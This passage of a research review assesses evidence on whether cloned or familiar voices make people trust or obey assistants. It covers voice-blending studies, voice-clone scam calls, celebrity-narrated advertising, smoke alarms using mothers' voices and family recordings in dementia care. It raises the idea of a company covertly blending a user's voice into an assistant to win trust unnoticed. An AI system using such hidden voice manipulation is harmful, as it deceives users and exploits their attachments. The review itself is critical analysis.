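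This idea is interesting but rests on very few people. Only 27% of the sample, or about 108 people, was unvaccinated. If they were spread evenly over the three groups, each group had 36, and only about half of those in the supposedly matched group would have had a real match. So the 38% may represent between seven and 14 people. Those in the matched group had also heard that the assistant was tailored to them, which could have made them wary however it sounded.

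Reinkemeier and Gnewuch, in *Match or Mismatch?* (2022), found no sign of such a backlash, but they didn't test persuasion. They asked 380 people to listen to a recording of someone buying a book from a voice assistant, and to imagine being the buyer. People whose personality matched the assistant's trusted it more. On a seven-point scale, they rated its honesty 5.02 on average, compared with 4.38 for people without a match, and the gaps for competence and goodwill were similar. Matching the assistant's gender to the user's made no significant difference. This is some evidence that the male default voice in the trust game did not fail merely because many of the players were women.

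The evidence for the personality finding is weaker than the evidence for the gender finding. Participants heard a male or female assistant at random, but the personality match depended on how they rated themselves and the assistant on words such as "cheerful", "enthusiastic" and "outgoing". Someone who liked the assistant might well rate it as both cheerful and honest, and if they also considered themselves cheerful, that counted as a match. Some of the apparent effect of personality could therefore come from liking the assistant.

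The two teams disagreed about what an extrovert sounds like. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch gave their extroverted voices a higher pitch, while the Penn State team describes extroverted voices as lower. *Social voice judgement is dyadic* avoids this problem by looking at the speakers' own personalities. Listeners found speakers with personalities like their own more likeable and trustworthy, particularly when the voice was unusual.

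Similarity in sound and in personality could well affect trust differently. Few people could describe their own timbre, but people notice speed and loudness much more easily, and an outgoing delivery can remind them of a salesman. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that the two kinds of similarity have different effects. Players in the trust game had no opinion of their partner before the message, while almost everyone had an opinion about COVID-19 vaccines. Perhaps either kind of similarity helps people trust a stranger's promise but does little to change a settled view. A cloned voice also copies some of the speaker's manner as well as the timbre, so the trust game can't separate their effects. An experimenter could separate them by giving a quiet person's cloned voice a loud, hurried delivery.

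### Would people notice?

A company that wanted the benefit of a similar voice without the customer knowing could blend the customer's voice with someone else's. In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how much blending it takes before people stop recognising themselves. They recorded 21 people reading two sentences aloud, cloned their voices and mixed each clone with that of a stranger of the same gender and similar age, in steps of 1%. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much each clip sounded like them.

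The percentage is the stranger's share of the mixed voice, so 0% is a clone of the participant and 100% is a clone of the stranger. The average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale at 35.2%, which means people stopped recognising the voice as their own when it was still about 65% theirs. This implies that an assistant could use a voice made half from its user's without most users realising.

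The exact threshold deserves little weight, because participants barely recognised even the unblended clones as their own voices. They rated those clones 4.36 on average, compared with 6.74 for real recordings of themselves, so the ratings had to fall by only a third of a point to cross the midpoint. Poor audio quality may partly explain the low starting point. The unblended clones scored about 2.1 out of 5 on an automatic quality measure, while the stranger's unblended voice scored above 3. A cleaner clone would probably stay recognisable with more of the stranger's voice mixed in.

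In another respect, the study may overestimate how much people notice, because its participants had nothing else to focus on. The same was true of the listeners who tried to spot voice clones in Barrington and colleagues' study.

Shimizu and colleagues also report that older people tolerated more blending before they stopped recognising themselves, by about six percentage points per decade of age. The researchers suggest that this makes older users more vulnerable. But the estimate comes from 17 people and only just reaches statistical significance. The result could equally mean that older people are better at spotting traces of themselves in a mixture, which would make them harder to deceive with a hidden blend.

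When people do recognise a voice as their own, many dislike it. Participants in the VoiceMorph study described feeling awkward and self-conscious, and one said that nobody really likes to hear their own voice. Hyun told Nautilus that the AI voices in her experiments were similar to the listener's but never exact copies, and that closer ones might seem creepy. In Rosi and colleagues' *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices* (2025), 47 people rated recordings and clones of voices, including their own. Shimizu and colleagues report that listeners who knew the speaker preferred the authentic recording, while strangers often preferred the more polished clone.

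In *Your robot, my voice*, Kuch, Heisler and colleagues (2025) gave an android robot a clone of its user's voice to make it more likeable. This is odder than hearing the clone from a loudspeaker, because the user sees their own voice coming from another face.

Participants in the VoiceMorph study did not have to trust or obey the voices, so the study does not show whether an unrecognised blend would persuade anyone. The trust game gives some reason to doubt that it would work as well as a full clone. People in that game were more willing to opt in when their partner's voice was closer to their own, so a company that diluted the voice enough to hide it might lose much of the advantage it wanted.

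## Do people comply more with the voice of someone they know?

No experiment seems to have tested whether people are more likely to do what an assistant asks when it speaks in the voice of someone they love. Most studies of familiar voices collect people's opinions. Those on compliance come from fraud research, where the voice is only one part of the deception.

*KinVoices* (Chan, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2021) came closest to studying ordinary use. The researchers surveyed and interviewed 25 people about assistants that speak like a friend or relative. Participants thought these voices were more engaging, more persuasive and safer than the usual assistant voices, but also eerier. The researchers then built an Alexa-based assistant that gave reminders in synthetic versions of friends' and relatives' voices, and three households used it for two weeks.

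"Persuasive" here describes what 25 people thought of the voices, not anything they did. The household trial involved real use, but it was meant to find out what people need from such a system and to suggest applications. Even if the three households had carried out every reminder, that would be weak evidence of compliance, because the users had set the reminders themselves. Someone who asks for a reminder to water the plants already wants to water them. A sister's voice might make the reminder harder to ignore, but it wouldn't have to change anyone's mind.

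### A lecturer and two content creators

Kuch and colleagues ran the two experiments that most directly compare a known voice with an unknown one. They tested whether a cloned voice makes people attribute its owner's traits to the speaker (trait transfer) or only reminds them of its owner (identity activation). Participants first rated a real person from memory. They then rated an animated character twice, once with a clone of that person's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's. The character's face and words stayed the same, and the order of the voices was random.

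The researchers measured the distance between ratings of the lecturer and ratings of the character. If a student gives their lecturer 6 out of 7 for likability and the character 4, the distance is 2. If the student gives the character 5 when it has the lecturer's voice, the distance falls to 1, which the researchers would count as a sign of transfer.

In the first experiment, 17 German students rated their own lecturer and then watched clips of about 14 seconds. With the lecturer's voice, the average distance fell from 2.56 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale for likability, and from 1.74 to 1.28 on a five-point scale for agreeableness. The distances for competence and the other four personality traits did not change significantly.

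The second experiment used the voices of two social media creators, and each participant rated the one they knew better. Of the 208 people who started, 65 remained after the researchers excluded those who dropped out, failed attention checks or did not know the creator well enough. Participants had to give the creator's real name and stage name. The clips lasted about 43 seconds and consisted of trivia statements.

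This experiment measured eight outcomes: the five personality traits, likability, competence and trust. Only extraversion changed significantly, with the average distance falling from 1.19 to 1.02 (p = .041). The first experiment's effects on likability and agreeableness did not reappear.

The extraversion result may well be luck. A p-value of .041 means that if the voice made no difference, a result at least this strong would still turn up about 4% of the time. But Kuch and colleagues ran eight tests without correcting for the number. If none of the eight effects is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because people who like a character also tend to trust it, so the outcomes are not fully independent. The most common correction would divide the 5% threshold by eight,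 lowering it to about 0.6%, and the extraversion result, at 4.1%, is far above that.

The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about .08. Kuch and colleagues registered this plan before collecting the data, so they did not choose the more favourable test afterwards. But preregistration does not reduce the chance of a false positive from running eight uncorrected tests.

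The first experiment is a little harder to dismiss in this way. Two significant results out of seven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time if the outcomes were independent. But likability and agreeableness are nearly the same question, so perhaps they should count as one result. The experiment had only 17 participants and one lecturer, so it needed a replication, and the larger experiment didn't reproduce its results.

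The second experiment found that people's trust in the character did not move significantly closer to their trust in the creator, but the known voice may still have affected trust. If a fan considers the creator a bit of a liar, and the familiar voice makes the character seem more honest than the creator, the fan's trust in the character has gone up even though the gap between the two ratings has grown. *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice* (Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report of the same experiments, adds that smaller gaps might reflect uncertainty instead of transfer. Someone who has no idea what to make of a character may tick the middle of every scale, which can accidentally bring their answers closer to their ratings of the real person.

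The participants' comments help to explain the weak results. People who heard the known voice often said they recognised it, so it did remind them of its owner. But many participants complained about the figure's stiff face, whichever voice they heard. Five comments described the unknown voice as fairly natural or pleasant, while only one described the known voice that way. People who expressed distrust mostly did so because they thought the trivia was wrong, not because of whose voice they had heard.

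Neither experiment measured compliance, because neither involved a request. Neither used the voice of someone the listener loved, either. The voices belonged to a lecturer, whom students may respect, and a creator, whom fans may adore. Kuch and colleagues acknowledge that family members and close friends could have different effects. The results are reasonable evidence that a cloned voice alone doesn't make people treat a cartoon figure as if it were the voice's owner, but weak evidence about how a son would respond to his mother's voice from a kitchen speaker he may talk to for months.

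### Friends and strangers judge the same clone differently

In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adults who were close to each other. Forty-seven of these adults rated clones and recordings of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, rated the same voices.

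Friends rated the cloned voices no higher, and sometimes lower, than the recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to rate them higher. The researchers suggest that cloning software shifts accents and speaking styles towards a norm that most people like.

A company that tests a clone on strangers could therefore badly misjudge how the speaker's family will react to it. The clone's disadvantage among people who know the speaker should shrink as clones improve, since listeners rated a clone higher on all four traits when they thought it sounded more like the original. But this is only a correlation, and people who liked a clone for other reasons may have rated its likeness more generously.

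Comparing clones with recordings doesn't show whether people trust a friend's cloned voice more than a stranger's, which is the more useful comparison for compliance. A man might trust a clone of his friend's voice less than the real voice, yet far more than any stock voice. The study also didn't require anyone to act on what they heard.

Early results from Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, suggest that knowing a voice well doesn't always help people spot a fake. She reports in an article for CREST Research that 120 people correctly identified AI-generated clips 63% of the time when the voice was Donald Trump's, but around 73% of the time when it was that of Linus Sebastian, who is much less famous.

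A comparison of two men can't establish much about fame, because one clone may have been better than the other. The listener who commented judged the clip more by whether the words fitted their opinion of Trump than by how it sounded. If people do the same with their relatives, a clone with an imperfect accent might still fool them as long as it said the sort of thing the relative would say. McVean plans to test the voices of family and friends next.

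### Celebrity voices and the effect of recognition

An older study used advertising to test whether people's feelings about a speaker affect how they respond to a message. In 2005, many television commercials used famous actors as narrators without naming them. Forehand and Perkins asked 232 students how much they liked various celebrities and brands for *Implicit Assimilation and Explicit Contrast* (2005). About a month later, the students watched real commercials for products such as Volvo cars and Lipton tea, narrated by David Duchovny, Donald Sutherland, David Hyde Pierce and Willem Dafoe. They then rated the brands again and tried to identify the voices.

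Liking an actor helped the brand only when the student didn't recognise his voice. Among students who did recognise it, those who liked the actor more changed their opinion of the brand less favourably than those who liked him less. Forehand and Perkins also compared students with the most and least favourable views of an actor. The table gives the average change in their opinion of the brand.

| | Liked the actor | Disliked the actor |
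|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the voice | +0.21 (128 responses) | −0.20 (76 responses) |
| Recognised the voice | −0.01 (45 responses) | +0.44 (18 responses) |

Forehand and Perkins explain the reversal as overcorrection. A viewer who recognises Duchovny may decide that his voice is no reason to prefer a phone company, then try to discount its influence and go too far. In the University of Washington (2005) press release about the study, Forehand says people did not want to appear irrational.

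The table's evidence for overcorrection is weaker than the press release suggests. When students recognised an actor they liked, their opinion of the brand barely changed, so recognition seems to have cancelled the benefit without doing any harm. Only students who recognised an actor they disliked clearly overcorrected, and that result is based on 18 responses. Students also were not randomly assigned to recognise a voice, and those who did may have watched more television or paid more attention to the advertisements.

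The students' first reactions may have differed from their stated opinions. Forehand and Perkins also used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when a brand shares a key with pleasant or unpleasant words. On this test, students who liked the actor more had more positive associations with the brand, whether or not they had recognised him. So a recognised voice may still affect what comes to mind, even if people correct for it when asked for their opinion. It is unclear whether the first reaction or the corrected opinion would matter more to someone half listening to an assistant while making dinner.

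Someone who gives an assistant their father's voice knows whose voice it is, so if these results carry over, they might discount the voice whenever they think it has no bearing on the advice. But the researchers deliberately chose actors with no special connection to the products, and they expect people to correct less for a voice's influence when the speaker seems relevant. This could be a particular problem with cloned voices. A woman whose sister is a doctor may see the sister's voice as a good reason to take an assistant's medical advice, although the sister had no part in it.

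An experiment with photographs also suggests that familiarity is most persuasive when people can't explain it. Weisbuch and Mackie (2009), in *False fame, perceptual clarity, or persuasion?*, flashed a woman's face four times to some of 55 female students, too briefly for them to notice. All the students then saw the face next to a weak argument for raising taxes to repair freeways. Those who had been exposed to the face rated the argument 3.33 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.36 for those who had not. But when the researchers first asked how sharp the photograph was, this advantage disappeared, with averages of 2.38 and 2.88 respectively.

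Weisbuch and Mackie argue that a face is easier to process the second time, and that people mistake this ease for a sign that the argument is good. People who have already attributed the ease to a sharp photograph don't also attribute it to the argument. The groups were very small, and the difference between 3.33 and 2.36 was not significant on its own, though the overall pattern was. Seeing four subliminal flashes of a face is also very different from knowing somebody. Still, they cite earlier work in which familiar speakers lost their advantage when people could recall having seen them before. The same may be true of a loved voice, since a husband who hears his wife's voice knows why it sounds familiar.

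Both lines of research imply that a trace of a known voice could persuade people more than an obvious copy. Nawshin (2023), in *Are Familiar Voices more Trustworthy?*, raised this concern about smart speakers, which hear the user's friends and relatives every day and could in principle blend some of their vocal features into the assistant's voice. Nawshin and colleagues planned to test this by having an assistant say the same sentence in voices that sounded more and more like a celebrity's. One of their sample sentences was that ChatGPT plays the best basketball, which suits the test because nobody already believes it.

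*Are Familiar Voices More Believable?*, by Nawshin, Freel and colleagues, describes two preparatory studies. The first, with 110 people, aimed to find out which celebrity voices Americans aged 18 to 26 know. The second, with 102 people, was used to choose voice clones that were familiar to different degrees. The researchers had not yet measured whether familiarity made the clones more believable.

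Researchers may also lack permission to clone the voices they want to test. According to Goizueta Business School's *The Voice of Alexa*, Samuel L. Jackson's Alexa voice prompted Rajiv Garg of Emory University to ask what such a voice could help sell. His team analysed more than 300 samples of celebrity speech but could not legally clone the celebrities' voices for an experiment, so they used computer voices in six styles, such as "friendly" and "ostentatious". The ostentatious voice made people more willing to buy a plainly advertised product and less willing to buy a luxurious one. The experiment tested styles of speaking, so it doesn't show whether people would comply more with Jackson than with someone who sounds like him.

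Voices modelled on characters raise a similar problem. Kuch and colleagues cite *Beyond words* (Figueroa et al., 2026) as evidence that such voices can affect how people engage with and evaluate a conversational AI. But people might talk longer to an assistant that sounds like a favourite character because it is fun, without being any more willing to follow its advice.

### What fraud adds to the evidence

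Phone scammers call to get people to comply, and those who do can lose a lot of money. Nautilus reports that a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro in California and claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, who was actually at work. He played a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice, and Del Mastro wired him $5,400.

A stranger demanded the money from Del Mastro, and the daughter's voice served as proof that she was in danger. Most parents who believed the story would pay, however little they usually trusted their child's advice. An assistant that speaks in the daughter's voice gives its user no such reason to obey, so any influence its voice might have would work differently.

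Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025), in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, staged such calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice that appeared to come from the first person's number. The researchers found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive. Both the recipients and the people whose voices were cloned thought the scam would work especially well if the caller claimed there was a family emergency.

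Unlike most other research on the subject, this study used voices that the listeners knew. But it had no control group. Nobody received the same call in a stranger's voice from the same number, or in the familiar voice from an unknown number. People who saw a friend's number on the screen would already have expected to hear that friend, and they may have complied largely because of that. The study collected people's accounts of the experience and looked for common themes, which is a good way to learn how such a call feels but can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number. Only seven people received calls, so any rate of compliance would also have been very uncertain.

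The largest experiment has the opposite weakness. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of one scam call each, drawn from five scripts. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The figure was 36.1% for a call from a sister in distress, in a cloned voice.

Participants heard a stranger's voice that the script presented as a sister's, because the researchers had prepared the recordings in advance and assigned participants to them at random. Comparing a clone of a stranger's voice with a recording of one does not test familiarity, so this result is not evidence that a loved voice more than doubles compliance.

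The script changed along with the voice. The other calls included one about a Mastercard account and one asking for a donation, and a sister in trouble is a stronger reason to act than a problem with a credit card. The odds of compliance were 5.33 times as high for the sister call as for the Mastercard call, which implies that roughly 10% of people would or might have complied with the Mastercard call. Some of that gap could come from the voice, but the experiment could not measure how much.

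The donation call is the best reason to think that the script mattered most. When a human voice read it, 32.6% of people said they would or might comply, though the caller didn't claim to be anyone they knew. The sister and the donation caller were less than four percentage points apart. If the 37 groups were of similar size, each had about 111 people, and a difference between two groups would have to be around 13 points to be statistically significant. A call about a grandmother and the police, also in a human voice, did worse than the donation call, at 24.1%.

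All these figures combine people who said yes with people who were unsure. They measure only stated intentions, so they may overstate how many people would comply. They could also understate compliance in a real emergency, because a participant who has no sister, or whose sister is in the next room, is unlikely to panic.

Heiding and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive people thought the caller was, whether they believed it was a human or an AI. As in Pias and colleagues' shopping experiment, the link could partly run the other way, with people rating the caller as more persuasive because they were willing to comply. Heiding and colleagues think the main danger of AI scam calls is that criminals can make them cheaply, not that AI has a superhuman power to persuade.

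Even in real cases, it isn't always clear that a familiar voice was used. *What the future holds* (2026), from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes "shock calls", in which someone posing as a police officer tells a parent that their child has had a serious accident, then briefly puts the supposed child on the line. Many parents are convinced that they heard their own child. The NCSC considers it possible that some callers use voice clones, but equally possible that frightened people think they recognise a stranger's voice. It cannot tell which happened in a given case, and it receives only a small number of reports of scams involving voice cloning.

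If the second explanation is right, the story can make the voice sound familiar. A parent who has just heard that their son is hurt expects to hear him crying, and may fill in the rest of his voice from memory. This would fit the high rate for the sister call, but would also mean that victims' reports tend to overstate how much cloning contributes.

The people in Sharevski and colleagues' study could think of no immediate defence except a family codeword, which a caller must give to prove who they are. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), which interviewed blind and partially sighted people about proving their identity, a woman said her family had agreed on codewords for real emergencies after older people she knew received fake emergency calls. No institution had advised them to do so. Another participant had heard AI imitations of voices and could not tell them from the real ones, which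 matters more to people who can't see a face to check who is speaking.

A codeword works because a clone copies how a person sounds but not what they know. It fails if the word is easy to guess or a frightened parent forgets to ask for it. It also doesn't protect against an assistant with a loved voice, since the assistant isn't lying about who it is.

### How to test the voice alone

A well-controlled experiment would have an assistant make a request in the same words in three voices: that of someone the participant loves, someone they know only slightly, such as a neighbour, and a stranger. Each participant would bring the first two people, who would both have to agree to have their voices cloned. The researchers would clone all the voices with the same software from recordings of the same length.

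The voices would still differ in warmth, age and clarity, but the researchers could control for that by swapping them between participants. Anna's brother would be the loved voice for Anna and the unknown voice for Ben, and Ben's wife would be the reverse. The same clips would then appear in both conditions, so a pleasant voice would help both equally. *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices* similarly played the same voices to friends and strangers. The researchers could also swap the neighbours' voices this way.

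Every participant would need to know that they were talking to an AI with a cloned voice. Otherwise, some might obey the loved voice because they thought the person was really on the line, and the experiment would be measuring the effect of deception. The AI should also have no animated face, since Kuch and colleagues' participants found theirs very distracting.

The neighbour's voice, which is known but not loved, is included to separate the effect of attachment from that of recognition. If people complied more with the loved voice than with the neighbour's, but no more with the neighbour's than with a stranger's, attachment would be the likely cause. If they complied equally with the loved voice and the neighbour's, and more with both than with the stranger's, recognising the speaker would be enough to increase compliance. If they complied equally with all three, that would suggest that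 the scripts explain most of the compliance in the fraud studies.

Agreeing to the request should require people to give something up, or nearly everyone will agree. One option is a trust game for real money, like the one in *Digital Lyrebirds*. The assistant should also make some requests that are plainly bad for the participant, and the researchers should record whether people ask questions or check the facts before they agree. To check for trait transfer, the researchers could ask each participant beforehand how much they trust the judgement of the person they brought.

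Such an experiment would need nearly 400 people for each voice, or almost 1,200 in total, to reliably detect a rise in compliance from 50% to 60%, and most of them would have to persuade two other people to take part. Having every participant hear all three voices would reduce the number needed, but people would soon guess what the experiment was about. The researchers should also choose one main outcome in advance, because testing eight outcomes, for example, would give them eight chances of a false positive.

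The same design could test emergencies if half the participants heard an urgent request for help and the other half heard a routine one. That would show whether a loved voice adds to the effect of a frightening script. The study would be hard to run ethically because participants would have to hear someone they love in distress. Warning them beforehand would make this acceptable, but it would also remove much of the fear.

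## Do family voices reduce resistance in care and emergencies?

Nursing homes have played recordings of relatives to people with dementia since at least the 1990s, and sleep researchers have tried waking children with their mothers' voices. These studies are the closest evidence on whether a loved voice lowers resistance. The listeners were attached to the speakers, unlike students listening to a lecturer, and the researchers mostly recorded what the listeners did instead of asking for their opinions.

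A recording carries the relative's real voice, without a clone's small errors, and the relative chose the words and meant them. But unlike an assistant that generates new speech, a recording can't answer a question or change the subject when the listener gets upset. The listeners in these studies were also asleep, delirious or living with severe dementia, while most people who talk to an assistant know that it is a machine. The results, good or bad, therefore don't settle whether a cloned voice would work in an assistant.

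### Waking children with their mothers' voices

Most household smoke alarms sound a high-pitched tone that often fails to wake children. *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments*, a review of research on waking, describes a 1999 test in family homes in which every adult woke both times the alarm sounded, but 85% of the children slept through it at least once.

Gary Smith, Mark Splaingard and their colleagues at a children's hospital in Columbus, Ohio, tested whether a mother's voice would work better than a tone. In their first study, they taught an escape routine to 24 children aged 6 to 12 and monitored their sleep. Each mother recorded a message in which she called her child's first name twice and told the child to wake up, get out of bed and leave the room. Every child heard the message and a tone, in random order, during the deepest stage of sleep.

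A parent voice alarm woke 96% of the children and prompted 83% to complete the escape routine, compared with 58% and 38% for a residential tone smoke alarm, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Parent Voice Alarm Superior to Residential Tone Smoke Alarm at Awakening Children* (2006). The Jamaica Observer's *Children who slept through fire alarm’s tone awoke to mothers’ voice alert* (2006) reported that, among the children who woke to both, the median waking time was 20 seconds with the voice and three minutes with the tone.

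The results don't show that children in deep sleep were responding to their mothers' voices in particular, because the message differed from the tone in several ways. It was spoken, gave instructions, included the child's name and came from the child's mother. Splaingard said at the time that nobody knew how much each of these contributed. Both alarms were also about four times as loud as a standard home alarm, so it wasn't clear that the voice would work at a normal volume. One manufacturer was already selling an alarm that let parents record their own message, and New Atlas' *The Vocal Smoke Alarm* (2006) described the familiar voice as its key aspect.

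The team's later trials separated these factors. The second trial, with 176 children aged 5 to 12, tested the mother's voice with and without the child's name, under more homelike conditions. The voice alarms woke 86% to 91% of the children, compared with 53% for the tone, according to Cattaraugus County's *Smoke alarms using mothers voice wake children better*. The median time to escape was 18 to 28 seconds with the voice alarms and 282 seconds with the tone. Including the name made no significant difference.

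Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Sound the Alarm* (2020), a summary of the series, says that children in this trial were about three times more likely to wake to a voice, but the percentages give a ratio of less than two. The larger number is probably a hazard ratio, which also reflects how quickly the children woke and which the team used in its other trials.

The third trial is the most important for the question of loved voices because it compared the mother's voice with a stranger's. Another 176 children each heard four alarms during the study: their mother's voice, an unknown woman's voice, a low-pitched tone and the usual high-pitched tone.

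| Alarm | Woke | Escaped within five minutes | Median time to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's voice | 138 (78%) | 138 (78%) | 23 seconds |
| Unknown woman's voice | 146 (83%) | 143 (81%) | 24 seconds |
| Low-pitched tone | 155 (88%) | 151 (86%) | 41.5 seconds |
| High-pitched tone | 87 (49%) | 85 (48%) | More than 300 seconds |

The stranger's voice woke eight more children than the mothers' voices. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was large enough to make a big advantage for the mother's voice unlikely. If the results for the two voices are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the mother's voice waking about 13 percentage points fewer children to about 4 points more. An interval that accounted for each child hearing both voices would probably be narrower, because a heavy sleeper is likely to sleep through either.

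The instructions may have mattered more than whose voice gave them. The children woke equally fast to the stranger's voice and the low-pitched tone, at a median of four seconds, but took 17 seconds longer to leave the room after the tone. *Optimizing smoke alarm signals* (Smith, Kistamgari and Splaingard, 2020) suggests that spoken instructions may help children through the confusion of waking suddenly.

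A fourth trial did not use mothers' voices. A man's voice, a woman's voice, and a woman's voice combined with a low-pitched tone each woke between 85% and 89% of the 188 children, compared with 56% for the high-pitched tone. The median time to escape was 12 or 13 seconds with these three alarms and 96.5 seconds with the high-pitched tone. Adults hardly needed the improvement, since all but one of the 150 that Smith and colleagues tested woke to every alarm.

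The 2006 result is still good evidence that a spoken alarm works better than a high-pitched tone, but no longer evidence that the mother's voice was the reason. Her voice was compared with a tone that was a very weak alarm, and a stranger's voice outperformed the tone just as easily. A company could make the same mistake by comparing an assistant that speaks in a loved voice with one that beeps.

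These trials are weaker evidence about resistance, because the children hardly resisted once they were awake. All 138 children who woke to their mother's voice escaped, as did 143 of the 146 who woke to the stranger's. The children had practised the routine and had no reason to refuse. Since nearly all of them obeyed the stranger, a mother's voice could do little to increase compliance. It might help more with a child who had never rehearsed and was frightened by an unknown voice.

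### Simulated presence therapy

People with dementia often do resist care, and relatives' voices have been used with them for longer. In *simulated presence therapy*, staff play the person a recording of a relative talking about happy memories and people they both love. The recording is often made to sound like one side of a telephone conversation. Someone with severe memory loss may hear the same recording many times without tiring of it.

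The idea of using family voices in care came from the observation that nursing home residents whose families visited more often were less agitated. In 1995, Woods and Ashley reported that tapes made by caregivers substantially reduced verbal aggression and social isolation among 27 residents. Their study had no randomised control group, so they could not tell whether the relative's voice mattered or any pleasant distraction would have worked.

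Two main theories try to explain why a relative's taped voice might calm people with dementia. One is that agitation expresses a need the person can no longer put into words, such as wanting their family, and the tape partly meets it. The other is that people with dementia become stressed as their surroundings stop making sense, and a familiar voice gives them something they still understand. Under either theory, a relative's voice should work better than a stranger's.

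*A Comparison of Two Treatments of Agitated Behavior in Nursing Home Residents* (Garland, Beer and colleagues, 2007) tested the therapy against a stranger's voice. The 30 residents, in Australia, had very severe dementia, averaging 2.5 out of 30 on a standard test of mental function. They heard three kinds of 15-minute tape: a relative's conversation, music they had once liked, and a psychologist reading from a gardening book in a neutral tone. Before, during and after each tape, researchers noted every two minutes whether the resident showed agitated behaviour.

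The family tape and the music both reduced physical agitation compared with usual care. Only the family tape significantly reduced verbal agitation, such as shouting. But the gardening book also worked better than the researchers had expected. Agitation fell by half or more in many residents and rose in others, though the bad reactions were mild and brief.

*Effects of Nonpharmacological Interventions on Disruptive Vocalisation in Nursing Home Patients* (Ahmed, Obieta and colleagues, 2022) lists the trial as a success for simulated presence but not for music. Only the family tape produced a significant result, but the difference between it and the music was not itself significant, so the trial does not establish that the family tape was better.

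Even if the relative's tape had clearly worked better than the gardening tape, this would not have shown that the voice was the reason, because the relative also talked about the resident's own life rather than plants. Researchers would need to have a stranger read the family's memories, or a relative read the gardening book, to find out whether the voice or the memories made the difference.

Abraha, Rimland and colleagues (2020) describe two older American trials in *Simulated presence therapy for dementia*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In one, Camberg and colleagues (1999) gave each of 54 residents three treatments in turn: a family tape, a tape of someone reading neutral newspaper articles, and usual care. Nurses recorded less agitation in their daily logs with the family tape than with usual care. Trained observers who didn't know which treatment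 a resident was getting saw no reduction, and staff reported none in weekly surveys.

Cohen-Mansfield and Werner's 1997 trial had almost the opposite pattern. It tested family videos, music and one-to-one company on residents who frequently shouted, complained or repeated themselves. Tape recordings and structured observation showed less of this behaviour with the videos, but nurses' ratings did not. The trial began with 60 residents and had usable results for 32. For four residents, staff or a volunteer made the video because relatives would not or could not, so those residents did not hear a family voice.

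The tapes may calm people while they are playing and lose their effect soon afterwards, which would fit all three trials. Garland and colleagues measured behaviour around the time the tape was played, as did the 1997 trial in its recordings and structured observations, and both found a benefit. In the 1999 trial, observers came on a fixed schedule whether or not a tape was playing, so they could easily have missed a short effect. The nurses' logs covered each use of the tape, but the nurses were judging a treatment they had just given, so their optimism could explain the result equally well.

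Abraha and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the therapy works. They found only these three trials, with 144 participants at the start and 116 in the final analyses, and rated the evidence as very low quality. None of the trials measured quality of life. The therapy may still have a real benefit, but these findings give little support for marketing a relative's cloned voice as a treatment for agitation.

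A family tape also takes more effort than music. Garland and colleagues found that relatives often struggled to remember enough happy events to fill one. Software that generates speech could supply more material, but it might invent events, as StoryFile's double did when it made up a career as a cat whistler for a reporter. A resident with severe dementia may not catch such mistakes, though relatives can.

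Shah, Basapur and colleagues (2025), in *Does an Audio Wearable Lead to Agitation Reduction in Dementia*, tested a more modern version, a device worn around the neck that plays recorded messages and music. Over ten weeks, agitation fell by at least 30% in six of nine residents, as rated by a relative and a professional carer. There was no control group, and the researchers had selected people who were markedly agitated at the start, some of whom would probably have improved anyway. The raters knew about the device, and two of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. Any benefit could also have come from the music rather than the messages, or the reverse, because residents heard both.

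### From calming people to helping them accept care

Most of these trials measured agitation rather than resistance to care. A resident who paces all afternoon may still let a nurse wash her without complaint, and one who sits quietly may resist when someone tries to undress him. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) describes people with dementia refusing care by moving away, stiffening their bodies, clamping their jaws or becoming angry.

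O'Connor and colleagues (2011) addressed resistance directly by using simulated presence with one nursing home resident at meals and medication times. Such a study can show whether the method works for that person, if the researchers start and stop it enough times, but not how many other residents would respond. Backhouse and colleagues rated this study low for rigour.

Their own review of 71 sources, supplemented by 15 interviews, gives a better idea of why a family voice might help. They concluded that people are more likely to accept care when they trust the caregiver and feel safe. Some refuse because they don't recognise the person undressing them or understand what that person wants. A daughter's voice explaining that the nurse has come to help could conceivably deal with both problems.

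The same review gives reasons for doubt. A resident's trust in a daughter might not extend to the nurse who is washing them. The review also links refusals to caregivers who don't listen, and a recording cannot respond to what the resident says. An assistant could, but it would also need to stop at the right time. An affectionate tone may not help either, since "elderspeak", a simplified, patronising and overly endearing way of talking to old people, is associated with more refusals. Clear, short instructions are associated with fewer, which fits the smoke alarm results.

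In hospitals, researchers have also tried family messages with patients who have delirium, a sudden confusion that is common in ill older people. Waszynski and colleagues (2018) enrolled 126 agitated patients who needed continuous observation, of whom 111 completed the trial. They randomly assigned patients to a one-minute video message from their family, a one-minute nature video or usual care. *Supportive Interventions Involving Family Carers of Patients With Delirium Superimposed on Dementia* (Ashton‐Gough, Lynch and Goodman, 2025) reports that the family videos reduced agitation by a small but statistically significant amount. The nature video also worked better than no video.

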